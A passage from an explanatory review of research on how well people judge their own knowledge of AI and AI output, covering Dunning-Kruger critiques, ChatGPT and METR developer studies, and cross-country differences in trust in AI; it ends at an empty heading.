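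The experienced students' lower score is weak evidence that they knew less, because the difference was only about half a question on a test with weak reliability. It is safer to say that they were more confident without knowing more, which agrees with the Searchlight poll. "Experienced" is also a generous label, since more than half of that group chose "moderate", meaning they had deliberately used generative AI more than a few times, and only four students used it every day. We also don't know that practice made them confident. Students who are enthusiastic about AI may use it more and also rate their skills more highly, while warier students may avoid it and read about its faults.

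Teachers with experience of AI were also more likely to overrate themselves, though here experience meant having learned about AI rather than having used it. Zhang and colleagues separately analysed the 186 teachers who had learned about AI. Of these, 75 rated themselves slightly above average but scored average or below on the test, 38 did the opposite, and 73 rated themselves highly and scored well. Of the 102 who had not learned about AI, 30 rated themselves low and also scored low.

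Zhang and colleagues contradict themselves about which teachers overestimated their knowledge. In their results section, they report overestimation only among teachers who had learned about AI, but in their discussion they describe it as milder in that group than among the others. The groups fit the first account better, because the closest case among teachers who had not learned about AI was a group of 33 with average self-ratings and slightly below-average scores. A little teaching may therefore raise confidence faster than knowledge, though confident teachers may also have been more likely to sign up for it.

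None of the three teams asked people how many questions they thought they had got right, so these studies can't show whether people overrate themselves on average, or by how much. The engineering students' mean self-rating of .64 and mean score of .58 are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't show that the students overrated themselves.

### People who say they know little

About half of the public does not overrate its knowledge of AI. In the Melbourne survey, 48% reported low knowledge, and 47% of the men and 60% of the women claimed no knowledge of the invented executives. Among the Taiwanese teachers as a whole, Zhang and colleagues found that more underrated themselves relative to their colleagues (59) than overrated themselves (43). Another 47 did well on the test but gave themselves only average ratings.

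People have not claimed to know more about AI as its use has grown, either. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, but average self-reported knowledge stayed at 2.6 on a five-point scale. Some countries were exceptions, such as Brazil, where the share who claimed at least moderate knowledge rose from 38% to 63%. But if using AI generally made people think they understood it, the average should have risen.

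The half who report low knowledge may also have misjudged themselves. If self-ratings barely predict test scores, many people who say they know little about AI probably know as much as those who say they know a lot. They could be good at checking AI output but leave it to others because they assume they aren't, while some of their more confident colleagues take on checks they can't do.

Of the Melbourne respondents, 83% were interested in learning more about AI, but those who already felt knowledgeable and capable tended to be the most interested, with a correlation of .48. A voluntary course on AI will therefore tend to attract people who already think they are good at it. To reach people who doubt their ability, employers and schools would probably have to make the course part of the normal working or school day.

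## Whether the gap is a product of how it is measured

Researchers often cite the Dunning-Kruger effect when people's ratings of their AI knowledge don't match their test scores, as Zhang and colleagues do in their study of Taiwanese teachers. Critics argue that the effect is mostly a product of how psychologists measure self-knowledge. If they are right, some of the apparent overconfidence about AI may also be a product of how it is measured.

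### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The effect takes its name from Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), which reported four studies of humour, grammar and logic. Participants in the bottom quarter were on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning attributed this to a "dual burden". Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar writes faulty sentences and can't see the faults, because judging a sentence takes the same knowledge as writing one. If this also holds for AI, the people who most need help checking a chatbot's answers will be the least likely to look for it.

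The results look less dramatic in raw scores. According to Scientific American, the bottom quarter of students got about 10 questions right on the 20-question logic test and the top quarter about 17, while both groups guessed about 14. The bottom quarter therefore overestimated their scores by about four questions, and the top quarter underestimated theirs by about three. Critics noticed that the two groups' guesses were nearly the same.

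### Regression to the mean

When two measures are only weakly correlated, people who are extreme on one are usually less extreme on the other. Very tall parents, for instance, tend to have children shorter than themselves. Krueger and Mueller argued in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) that this regression to the mean, together with most people's belief that they are better than average, explains the 1999 pattern.

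Suppose people take an AI quiz and then say which percentile they think they reached. Their scores and self-placements correlate at 0.2, the two are equally spread out, and the average self-placement is the 65th percentile. The average self-placement at any given score is then

self-placement = 65 + 0.2 × (tested percentile − 50)

| Quarter of test scores | Average tested percentile | Average self-placement | Difference |
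|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second | 37.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Third | 62.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

A chart of these figures looks much like the one from 1999, although everyone in the example follows the same rule and has equally little insight. Ackerman and colleagues drew such a chart from simulated data with a correlation of 0.19, according to *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022). McGill University reports that Patrick McKnight, a psychologist who used to teach the effect to his students as a warning, decided it was an artefact after reproducing another team's simulations.

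Regression does not explain why the group as a whole is wrong. The average tested percentile has to be 50, so people who place themselves at the 65th on average overrate themselves by 15 points. Regression only determines how that error is spread across the quarters. The individual errors are also real if the test is accurate. A man at the 12th percentile who thinks he is at the 57th may skip a check he needs, whether he is unusually blind to his own mistakes or just as bad at guessing as everyone else.

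The limits of a scale can produce the same pattern. A student who usually gets 95 marks out of 100 has little room to guess too high and plenty of room to guess too low, while the reverse is true near zero. Magnus and Peresetsky built a model on this idea and fitted it to predictions by 665 economics students in Moscow. The model reproduced the Dunning-Kruger pattern without assuming that weak students are less self-aware than strong ones.

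The Moscow students didn't overestimate themselves on average, either. They predicted their marks halfway through a statistics exam and earned a bonus for coming within three marks. Their average prediction was 38.6 out of 100, and their average mark was 39.8. The average prediction stayed between 37.5 and 39.3 in all four years, but the average mark ranged from 33.3 to 43.0. Students overestimated themselves by five marks in the year with the lowest marks and underestimated by three or four in the others.

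This fits Moore and Healy's account, in which people lean on prior expectations and so overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) applies a similar idea to differences in ability. The same task is harder for weak performers, so they may overestimate themselves for the same reason everyone does on hard tasks. A single AI quiz therefore can't show whether the public overestimates its knowledge in general.

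### Confidence in single answers

Critics also object to "double-dipping", in which researchers use the same test score to sort people into groups and to calculate how far they overrated themselves. Bad luck on the test can then both put people in the bottom group and make them look overconfident. Researchers can avoid this by sorting people with one set of questions and comparing their self-estimates with their scores on another.

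In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues tested 151 students and graduates, mostly from the University of Edinburgh. Participants first solved 48 visual reasoning puzzles, which gave a separate measure of their skill, and then another 90. They rated their confidence after each of the 90, from "very uncertain" to "very certain", and estimated their score and rank at the end. Less skilled participants still overestimated themselves more, so luck on the test does not explain the whole pattern.

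The confidence ratings, however, contradicted the popular idea that incompetent people are arrogant. Weak performers were less confident than strong ones, and about as confident as the strongest performers were about the puzzles they got wrong. But they had more trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones. McIntosh and colleagues attribute this to a lack of information about the puzzles, not to poor self-monitoring, because weak performers made equally good use of the information they had. They concluded that the Dunning-Kruger pattern came from vague guesses about overall performance, which were pulled towards the middle of the scale.

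If the same is true of people who use chatbots, someone who knows little about medicine may be as unsure of a chatbot's medical advice as she should be and still not know which sentence to doubt. Telling her to be less confident would not help her identify that sentence.

McIntosh and colleagues allow an exception for people who follow a wrong rule, because they can give wrong answers with high confidence. This may matter more for AI than for visual puzzles, because nearly half of US adults in the Searchlight poll thought that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. Anyone who firmly believed this, rather than just guessing, had a wrong rule for judging AI output.

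David Dunning has defended the effect in The Psychologist, citing a 2021 study in which the people who were worst at telling fake news from real news showed little awareness of this and were the most willing to trust and spread false stories. Checking a chatbot's answers is more like judging news than solving puzzles, so the Edinburgh result may not carry over to AI.

### Whether the least able know themselves less well

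Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski proposed a different test in 2020. They dropped the four groups and examined how self-ratings varied across the whole range of ability. If the least able had the least insight, their self-ratings would be scattered more widely around the trend. The trend would also curve, because self-ratings would follow ability more closely at the top than at the bottom. Among 929 people who rated their intelligence and took an intelligence test, Gignac and Zajenkowski found neither pattern. The correlation between ability and the size of people's errors was −.05.

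*Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (Hiller, 2023) argues that the way the two researchers converted people's self-ratings into IQ scores may have hidden the effect. People rated themselves from 1 to 25, and the researchers counted each step as five IQ points, so a rating of 20 became an IQ of 135, which only about 1% of people reach. Hiller argues that someone who chooses 20 more likely means that she is smarter than about 80% of people, which would be an IQ of about 112. If so, the conversion exaggerated how much able people overrated themselves and made the errors of less able people look smaller. Hiller acknowledges that he is guessing what respondents meant.

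Later results are divided. *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) used 18 ability tests taken in childhood and adolescence by 4,429 people born in Britain in one week of 1970. Self-assessments followed ability more closely among the more able, as the effect predicts, but the participants were children and teenagers saying whether they were clever or good at subjects such as mathematics, rather than adults estimating a score. *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect* (Gignac, 2024) concludes that the effect has a negligible influence on a small part of the population, and *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* reports the result stated in its title. The effect may therefore be real but small, and it may depend on the subject. AI literacy researchers usually report correlations, which can't show whether the effect exists for AI because each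 correlation describes the whole group rather than its weakest members.

### Unreliable scales

Regression explains what a weak correlation does to a chart, but not why the correlation is weak. Random error in the measures can weaken it. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the self-rating)

If the true correlation were 0.5 and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.35 (0.5 × √0.48). They would therefore underestimate how well people know themselves.

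The correlations in the AI literacy studies are too low for measurement error to be the main explanation. In the study by Markus and colleagues, the test had a reliability of .83 and the self-rating .77, so a true correlation of .5 between them would have appeared as about .40, but they found .04. For error alone to shrink .5 to .04, both measures would need a reliability of about .08. Correcting for error makes more difference for the Taiwanese teachers, because each part of their test and questionnaire was fairly short and therefore less reliable. It raises the highest correlation, for understanding AI, from .24 to about .32, but raises the one for evaluating AI only from .10 to about .12.

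Reliability is a bigger problem for short tests. The Louisville students' 11-question test had a reliability of .53, and by the standard formula for lengthening a test, it would need about 39 questions of similar quality to reach .80. Markus and colleagues' 18-question version of their own test is reliable overall, but its six parts have reliabilities of only .39 to .56. An employer could use it to compare groups of staff, but not to find out whether a particular person is worse at evaluating AI than at understanding it.

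### Questions about different things

Self-ratings and tests can also disagree because they cover different things. A shop owner who is good at using a chatbot to write to suppliers, but can't explain how it produces text, might rate their knowledge of AI highly and score poorly on a test of how chatbots work.

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent such a mismatch by basing the test and the questionnaire on the same four-part definition of AI literacy and writing most of the test questions as classroom scenarios. But one question about using AI asked which of four video game tasks best suited a chatbot with a high "temperature", a setting that makes its output more varied. The correct answer was brainstorming new character designs. A teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot every day may never have seen this setting, so a wrong answer would not refute her claim to be skilled at using AI for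 daily tasks.

Teachers' self-ratings did not correlate more strongly with the corresponding parts of the test than with other parts, though they should have if mismatched content were the main problem. Ratings of their skill at using AI correlated .18 with the questions on concepts and .10 with those on practical and ethical use. Ratings of how well they evaluate AI correlated .17 with the questions on concepts and .10 with those on evaluation. These differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that matching the content strengthens the correlation.

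A sceptic can still object that a multiple-choice question about using AI measures what people know about good practice, not how they actually work. Researchers could only answer this objection by watching people work with AI and judging the results. Until they do, the tests are better evidence against people's claims to understand AI than against their claims to get things done with it.

AI is also changing faster than the tests. Markus and colleagues warn that some of their questions could become obsolete and that the test will need regular revision. An outdated answer key does the most damage when people who follow the subject closely lose marks for answers that are now correct. They would rate themselves highly but score lower than they should, so the test would make them look overconfident. Questions about which products contain AI, or what chatbots cannot do, are the most likely to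 become outdated. A question about whether to check a summary against the original paper should last longer, because the right answer doesn't depend on how the summary was made.

### A comparison with adult skills in Canada

An analysis of Canadian adults avoids some of these problems. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) mostly simulates how Canadians would react to AI policies, but an appendix analyses real answers from 10,455 adults in the OECD's international survey of adult skills. The survey tested literacy, numeracy and problem-solving, then asked people what share of the questions they thought they had answered correctly, in five bands from "20% or less" to "81–100%". It did not cover knowledge of AI, so the results can only suggest how people might judge themselves on an AI test.

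Many studies measure overconfidence with a difference score, the self-estimate minus the test score, so bad luck on the test makes a person look more overconfident. The Canadian analysis instead compares each person's self-estimate with the typical self-estimate of people with the same measured skill. It classifies the tenth of adults with the highest self-estimates relative to these peers as overconfident.

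By this measure, 12.1% of men were overconfident, compared with 8.3% of women, which fits the finding that men more often claimed to know made-up AI executives. Overconfidence was more common among people with a bachelor's degree (11.6%) than among those who had left school early (8.1%), which does not fit the stereotype that less educated people are more boastful. People who said they had tried hard on the test were also more likely to overrate themselves, perhaps because they took their effort as a sign of success.

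If all low-skilled adults overrated themselves by the same amount, this method would count that as normal for their skill level. The finding that about 10% of adults in every skill group were overconfident therefore does not show that the least able judge themselves as well as everyone else. The analysis also does not show whether Canadians overestimate themselves on average. About 69% said they got more than 60% of the questions right, but the public data don't include their actual scores.

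The survey does show that people can judge their own performance fairly well. More skilled adults gave clearly higher estimates, a relationship equivalent to a correlation of about .6 on the statistical model's scale. In the Edinburgh experiment, people's estimated and actual scores correlated at .47. Both figures are far above the .04 to .24 for AI literacy.

The difference may be partly due to what people were asked to judge. The Canadians and the Edinburgh participants were asked about a test they had just taken, whereas the people in the AI studies rated their knowledge of AI in general. People may also have learned how good they are at reading and arithmetic from decades of school marks and bills, but had little feedback on their knowledge of AI. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people an AI test and then asking how many questions they got right. If the correlation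 rose to .5, the vague wording of the self-ratings would explain most of the difference.

### Which claims survive

The claim that people have weak self-insight holds up best. The regression argument does not count against it, because that argument starts from the fact that self-ratings are only loosely related to scores. Unreliable scales and mismatched questions explain part of why the relationship is weak, but not a correlation as low as .04. Koch similarly argues that, whether or not the Dunning-Kruger effect is real, the confidence of people who work with AI can diverge from their performance when they get little independent feedback. However, the claim about weak self-insight concerns general self-ratings, and people may judge themselves more accurately on a specific task.

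The claim that people overestimate their AI knowledge on average is plausible but largely untested. Regression to the mean can't create an average error, but the AI literacy studies didn't measure one because they compared ratings and scores on different scales. In other subjects, people can appear overconfident or underconfident depending on what they are asked. On average, the Edinburgh participants placed themselves at the 58th percentile, which is too high, yet guessed that they had scored 62 out of 100 when they had scored 78. The best evidence of excess confidence about AI is that people claim to know invented names, since those claims are false however the test is designed. This shows that many people claim knowledge they lack, but not how much the public overrates what it knows.

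The claim that the least knowledgeable people are the most overconfident about AI has the weakest support. Most of this pattern would appear even if everyone judged their own knowledge equally well, and researchers disagree about whether any of it remains once they account for this. People who know little about AI may still be worse at telling which of its answers are wrong, and they would need help with that even if they were modest about their abilities.

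## Whether knowing more about AI makes people better judges of its output

Teaching people about AI would help them recognize its wrong answers only if general knowledge of AI helped them judge particular answers. The best-known evidence that it doesn't comes from two experiments with logic problems.

### Logic problems with ChatGPT

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, reports a study in which 246 people in the United States answered 20 multiple-choice problems from the Law School Admission Test. Each problem appeared next to a chat window running GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT in 2024, and participants had to send it at least one message per problem. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had got right. The comparison group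 was 3,543 people who had answered the same problems without AI in an earlier study.

People using ChatGPT got 13.0 problems right on average, against 9.5 in the comparison group. On average they thought they had got 16.5 right, though nobody scored above 16. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so people would have done slightly better by copying all its answers.

For the second experiment, the team recruited a new comparison group and offered a bonus for accurate estimates.

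| | Average score | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With ChatGPT (245 people)** | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| **Without AI (207 people)** | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People without AI overestimated themselves just as much, which suggests that people overestimate themselves on these problems whether or not they use AI. Aalto University nevertheless announced the research with the headline that AI use makes us overestimate our performance. The first experiment had found that ChatGPT users overestimated themselves more, but its comparison group came from a different study.

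Other answers from participants in the first experiment suggest that their error came from a higher opinion of ChatGPT after using it, not of themselves. Both before and after the task, they thought they would get 11.6 problems right without AI. But their estimate of what ChatGPT would get right on its own rose from 16.5 to 17.7, even though it got almost a third of the problems wrong. A few of these estimates must have been above 20, which is impossible, but the estimate rose in every quarter of the sample.

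They also had little idea which of their answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, ChatGPT users' confidence in the second experiment averaged 86 for right answers and 83 for wrong ones. The researchers also calculated the probability that a person was more confident about a randomly chosen right answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give .50, and the result was .62 for ChatGPT users and .61 for people without AI. ChatGPT therefore made people more confident but no better or worse at spotting their mistakes.

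Most participants made little effort to question the AI. In the first experiment, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the problem and accepting the answer. According to Aalto University's announcement, most users rarely sent more than one prompt per problem. The average was higher, at 2.4, which is possible if a minority sent many. But about three-quarters of the messages largely repeated the text of the problem, leaving fewer than two other messages for every three problems.

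These results may not apply to everyday use, where people choose when to consult a chatbot and may know more about the subject. They also depend on how often the AI is wrong. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, notes that the pattern could shift as models become more accurate. If a newer model got 19 of the 20 problems right, people who copied its answers and guessed that they had got 17 right would underestimate their score.

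### People who say they understand AI

The finding about AI literacy is weaker than the one about overestimation. Participants rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. Those who reported more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, with correlations of .21 and .20 in the two experiments. In the first experiment, participants overestimated their scores by 3.5 problems on average. Someone who rated their technical understanding one standard deviation above average (5.4 rather than 3.8) would have overestimated by about 4.3.

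Critical appraisal is closer to what oversight requires, and its correlations with overestimation were only .10 and .14, the first of which could be due to chance. Both correlations for practical use could also be due to chance. These results suggest that people who claimed to know more about AI were no better at judging themselves, but they are too weak to show that people who know more are worse at it. Everyone had the same assistant, so catching its mistakes was an obvious way to score higher, but none of the three ratings was clearly related to scores.

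In the Melbourne survey, people who reported more AI literacy also reported engaging more critically with AI. This seems to contradict Fernandes and colleagues, but a single tendency could produce both results. Someone who generally thinks well of her own abilities will say that she understands AI, that she checks its answers carefully, and that she got 17 problems right. Fernandes's team did not give the literacy questionnaire to the group without AI, so we can't tell whether people who rate their AI literacy highly also overestimate themselves when they work alone. If they do, the correlation between rated literacy and overestimation has little to do with AI.

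Self-ratings can also miss real improvement. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of pupils using a chatbot for a science task, self-ratings predicted neither how pupils managed their use of the chatbot nor how well they did on the task. A workshop affected their behaviour more clearly than their ratings, so a school that evaluated the workshop by questionnaire could have concluded that it had barely worked.

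### Knowing less and wanting AI more

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing what people know. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) did this in six studies, using tests with 17 or 25 questions, and reported the results in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. People with lower scores were generally more willing to use AI. But when the team asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all of them chose those who knew more about AI.

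In one study, 1,006 people chosen to represent the US population rated whether they would prefer a human or an AI system to carry out tasks such as creating a recipe or thinking up a funny story, on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the AI). Preference for AI was about 0.1 points lower for each additional correct answer on the 25-question test, so a ten-answer difference corresponded to about one point. The relationship was weaker in a study of general attitudes to AI products, at 0.04 points per answer on the 17-question test.

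Tully and colleagues propose that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it because it seems more magical to them. Someone who assumes that only a being with a sense of humour can judge a joke may be awestruck when a computer does it, while someone who knows that the system is matching patterns will be less impressed. Low scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and these answers statistically accounted for part of their greater willingness to use AI.

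A further experiment tested the explanation with pairs of tasks from the same field, such as writing an opinionated editorial and checking facts for a news outlet. Low scorers were more willing than high scorers to give AI the tasks that seemed to need human qualities, but less willing to give it the others. This makes it unlikely that low scorers simply like all technology. In one study, they also thought AI less capable than high scorers did and were more afraid of what it might do to humanity. These results show that people can find AI magical without thinking it especially capable, though marketing it as magic may still lead consumers to overestimate it, as the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns.

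Careless answering may explain some of the relationship between test scores and interest in AI, because people who don't read the questions score badly and may tick middling answers about AI. In a study of 234 students, 42% failed an attention check, but the result held when the researchers excluded them. The researchers also didn't teach anyone about AI, so the studies can't show that learning about it reduces people's interest.

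The country-level analysis is less convincing. Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries, using a 2021 Ipsos survey to measure attitudes to AI and an index of AI "talent" to measure literacy. In countries with twice the talent score, the average share of people who agreed with four statements about AI, such as that it makes their lives easier, was about six percentage points lower. The difference was about four points after adjustment for life expectancy, education and income. But the index draws on AI job titles, programming activity and online courses, so it mainly measures how many specialists a country has, and a country can have many specialists even if its public knows very little about AI.

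These results are compatible with those of Fernandes and colleagues because the two teams measured different outcomes. Someone who finds chatbots magical may use them often and still know that he can't judge their answers, while a programmer who rarely uses one may overestimate her score when she does. The teams also defined literacy differently, and since self-ratings barely predict test scores, the "more literate" people in one set of studies may not resemble those in the other.

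| | How researchers measured AI literacy | What they compared it with | Result for people with higher literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Melbourne survey** | Self-rating | Self-reported critical engagement | More critical engagement |
| **Fernandes and colleagues** | Self-rating | Difference between guessed and actual score | Slightly more overestimation |
| **Tully and colleagues** | Test | Willingness to use AI | Usually less willing |

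None of the three studies both tested people's knowledge of AI and recorded whether they caught its mistakes, so this research doesn't establish whether teaching people about AI would make them better overseers.

### Knowledge of the subject

A French study came closer, because the researchers knew which of ChatGPT's answers were poor. *Investigating Middle School Students' Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) describes 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 who worked on science problems with the chatbot. In slides about the study, Oudeyer (2025), one of the researchers, puts the number of pupils at 72 and describes six homework-style exercises. For each exercise, the researchers offered suitable and unsuitable prompts, some of which lacked context ChatGPT needed. Pupils judged the prompts and could use them if they wished. Oudeyer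 reports an average success rate of 51%.

The pupils rated most of the low-quality answers as useful. Those who claimed to understand ChatGPT better and use it more were worse at choosing prompts and judging answers. This is more worrying than the law-school results because it involves judging the AI's answers, not just estimating one's own score. But the sample was small and literacy was again self-reported, so the results are better evidence about pupils who think they understand ChatGPT than about pupils who do.

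The pupils may have lacked knowledge of science. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions* (2023) found that physics students could judge ChatGPT's answers adequately as long as they knew enough physics. When they didn't, they had trouble telling complete solutions from answers that contained nothing false but missed the main point. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since then, but the difficulty remains. Readers have to know the main point to notice that an answer leaves it out, and they can't learn it from a lesson on how chatbots work.

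### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A trial published in July 2025 by METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests that experienced programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them, even though they know their subject and most have used AI tools. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

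Expertise helped these developers judge the code that AI generated for them, and they rejected more than half of it. But they did each task only once, so they could not compare how long the same task took with AI and without it.

METR started a new trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were an estimated 4% faster, also with a range that included no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable and thought the true benefit was probably larger, partly because many developers had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The slowdown found in the first trial therefore applies to the tools of early 2025. If the 18% estimate is right, a developer who had always believed that AI saved him a fifth of his time would now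 be nearly correct, even though he had not become a better judge of it.

### Output, understanding, self-assessment and calibration

Koch offers a more general explanation of why people misjudge themselves when they work with AI. It starts from the claim that they judge themselves by the polished work they produce with it rather than by what they understand. Koch calls the result "metacognitive decoupling" and defines it by three conditions, each about what changes when people use AI:

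change in output ≫ change in understanding

change in self-assessment ≈ change in output

change in calibration ≤ 0

Suppose a student knows she would get 50 out of 100 for an essay on her own, and she gets 80 with AI. Her own grasp of the subject improves from 50 to 55. If she judges herself by the essay, she will think she is at 80 and overestimate herself by 25 points, though her estimate was accurate before she used AI. Koch doesn't expect this to happen to everyone. People with real expertise or outside feedback should be less affected, because they have something other than the AI's output to judge themselves by.

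The first condition has good support. Koch cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students, in which a GPT-4 tutor raised performance during practice by 48%. When the students later worked without it, they did 17% worse than those who had never had it, so they had learned less despite doing better in practice. A second tutor, designed to make students do their own reasoning, raised practice performance by 127% and largely avoided this harm.

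The second condition is doubtful. Koch relies mainly on a study by Fernandes and colleagues, whose participants gave higher estimates of their scores when they had ChatGPT. But the question asked how many problems they had solved "using the AI", so they were right to count its help. When asked how they would have done without it, they gave the same estimate as before they started. They had not mistaken ChatGPT's work for their own ability after using it for an hour or less, though months of use might have a different effect.

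The third condition is easy to meet, because calibration only has to stay the same. Fernandes and colleagues' second experiment meets it, since both groups overestimated themselves by nearly four problems, but it provides no evidence that AI made the overestimation worse. Koch also relies on their finding that AI flattened the Dunning-Kruger pattern. But in the first experiment's raw scores, the bottom group still overestimated itself by 4.5 problems, compared with 1.7 for the top group, so the flattening depends on the researchers' statistical model.

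Later evidence is mixed. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people's problem-solving over three rounds and found that as they used AI more, the gap between how well they thought they did and how well they did widened, especially on complex problems. They also became less confident that they could verify its answers. This fits Koch's account, though other things may also have changed between rounds. *Designing Against Deskilling* fits it less well. Koch's account predicts that people who had used an AI assistant would overestimate their performance, but in that experiment both they and the other participants underestimated it on average. The AI users also told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as the others did.

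Koch acknowledges that most of the studies cover only part of the account and a narrow range of tasks. For a full test, researchers would need to follow the same people with and without AI, grade their work, test them on it without help, and ask them separately how good the work is and how much of it they could have done alone. If participants overrated only the work, they would need better information about how often the AI is wrong, but if they also overrated themselves, they would need to find out what they can do without it.

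## Why people in emerging economies trust AI more

In surveys, people in emerging economies report knowing more about AI and trusting it more than people in rich countries do. But researchers have tested people's knowledge of AI, or watched them work with it, mostly in rich countries such as Germany, France and the United States. The trust reported in emerging economies may be well placed if people there know as much as they say. Otherwise, they may be accepting mistakes that warier people would catch. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because the largest surveys miss many people in poorer countries.

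### The size of the difference

In the Melbourne survey, Gillespie and colleagues asked people how willing they were to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it. In emerging economies 57% were willing, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The gap between the two groups was about as large on most of the other questions.

| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies | Difference |
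|---|---|---|---|
| **Willing to trust AI** | 57% | 39% | +18 |
| **See AI as trustworthy** | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| **Report moderate or high knowledge** | 64% | 46% | +18 |
| **Say they can use AI effectively** | 74% | 51% | +23 |
| **Have had training in AI** | 50% | 32% | +18 |
| **Use AI at least every few months** | 80% | 58% | +22 |
| **Feel worried about AI** | 56% | 64% | −8 |

The pattern held when the team controlled for age and education. But trust varied widely within each group, from 79% in Nigeria to 41% in Poland among emerging economies, and from 54% in Norway to 25% in Finland among advanced ones. Poles were no more willing to trust AI than Americans, and Norwegians were more willing than Mexicans.

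Six countries (Nigeria, India, Egypt, China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia) raise the average for emerging economies considerably. Average trust in the other eleven is about 50%, which is 11 points above the advanced economies, compared with 18 points when all seventeen are included. The two groups also don't divide strictly by income, since the United Arab Emirates counts as an emerging economy but has a higher income per head than Greece or Portugal.

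In the 2026 results for Asia and the Pacific (Ipsos, 2026), too, excitement about AI did not consistently fall as national income rose. AI excited 83% of people in China and 76% in Indonesia, but only 40% in New Zealand and 36% in Australia. South Korea, an advanced economy, came close to Indonesia with 74%.

### Benefits, hopes and institutions

The Melbourne team's main explanation is that people in emerging economies benefit more from AI. The survey listed twelve benefits, such as less time spent on repetitive tasks, and asked people whether they had experienced or observed each one. Averaged over the list, 82% of people in emerging economies said yes, compared with 65% in advanced ones. People who expected or reported more benefits tended to trust AI more, with correlations between .42 and .57.

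Benefits can probably explain only part of the difference in trust. If someone who has seen all twelve benefits were 50 percentage points more likely to trust AI than someone who has seen none, the 17-point difference in benefits would produce an 8.5-point difference in trust (0.17 × 50), about half of what the survey found. The benefits may also be larger in emerging economies, which a yes-or-no question can't measure. But people who already like AI may be quicker to notice its benefits.

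Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI is more valuable where it fills gaps, such as a shortage of doctors. This is plausible, but their results don't test it well. Healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries, including many with plenty of doctors. The survey also described healthcare AI as a tool that doctors use to diagnose and treat patients, so people weren't asked whether they would trust it without a doctor. Emerging and advanced economies differed most on three benefits: greater fairness (66% against 43%), more creativity (80% against 59%) and better outcomes for people (84% against 64%). Better outcomes fit the scarcity explanation, but greater creativity has little to do with scarcity. Scarcity is also an unlikely reason for high trust in the United Arab Emirates.

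Ipsos puts more weight on hope, saying that people in emerging economies expect AI to help their countries advance and are more willing to see the status quo change. The 2026 results partly fit this explanation. In China, 77% expected AI to improve the economy, as did 65% in India, while more Australians and New Zealanders expected harm than improvement. South Korea fits less well, because most people there were excited about AI, but 55% thought it would worsen the job market and only 14% thought it would improve it.

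*World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), a survey by the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, drew on earlier research to argue that people are most positive about a technology where companies develop it, because they expect to share in the wealth. People in countries that only buy the technology may feel the disruption more than the benefits. This theory predicts less optimism in poor countries, which is what the charity found. Ipsos found more optimism there, and its own theory predicts that result. Each explanation came with the results it explains, so neither has passed an independent test.

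In the Melbourne team's statistical model, the strongest influence on trust was confidence in institutions, which covers both the laws that govern AI and the organisations that develop and use it. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) allows a partial check with a different sample. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89% did, compared with 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. But only 46% did in Nigeria and 36% in Brazil, which are also emerging economies. The average was 56% across the 11 emerging economies and 54% across the 14 advanced ones, so the two groups barely differed.

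Pew and the Melbourne team both surveyed 23 of these countries. Across them, trust in the country's ability to regulate AI was only weakly correlated with trust in AI (about .2), and the correlation was slightly negative without India. Confidence in government may help explain India, but it doesn't explain Nigeria, where the Melbourne survey found the highest trust in AI. Confidence in technology companies is a more likely explanation. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies had high confidence in these companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, while people in advanced economies had less.

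### Age, news and knowledge

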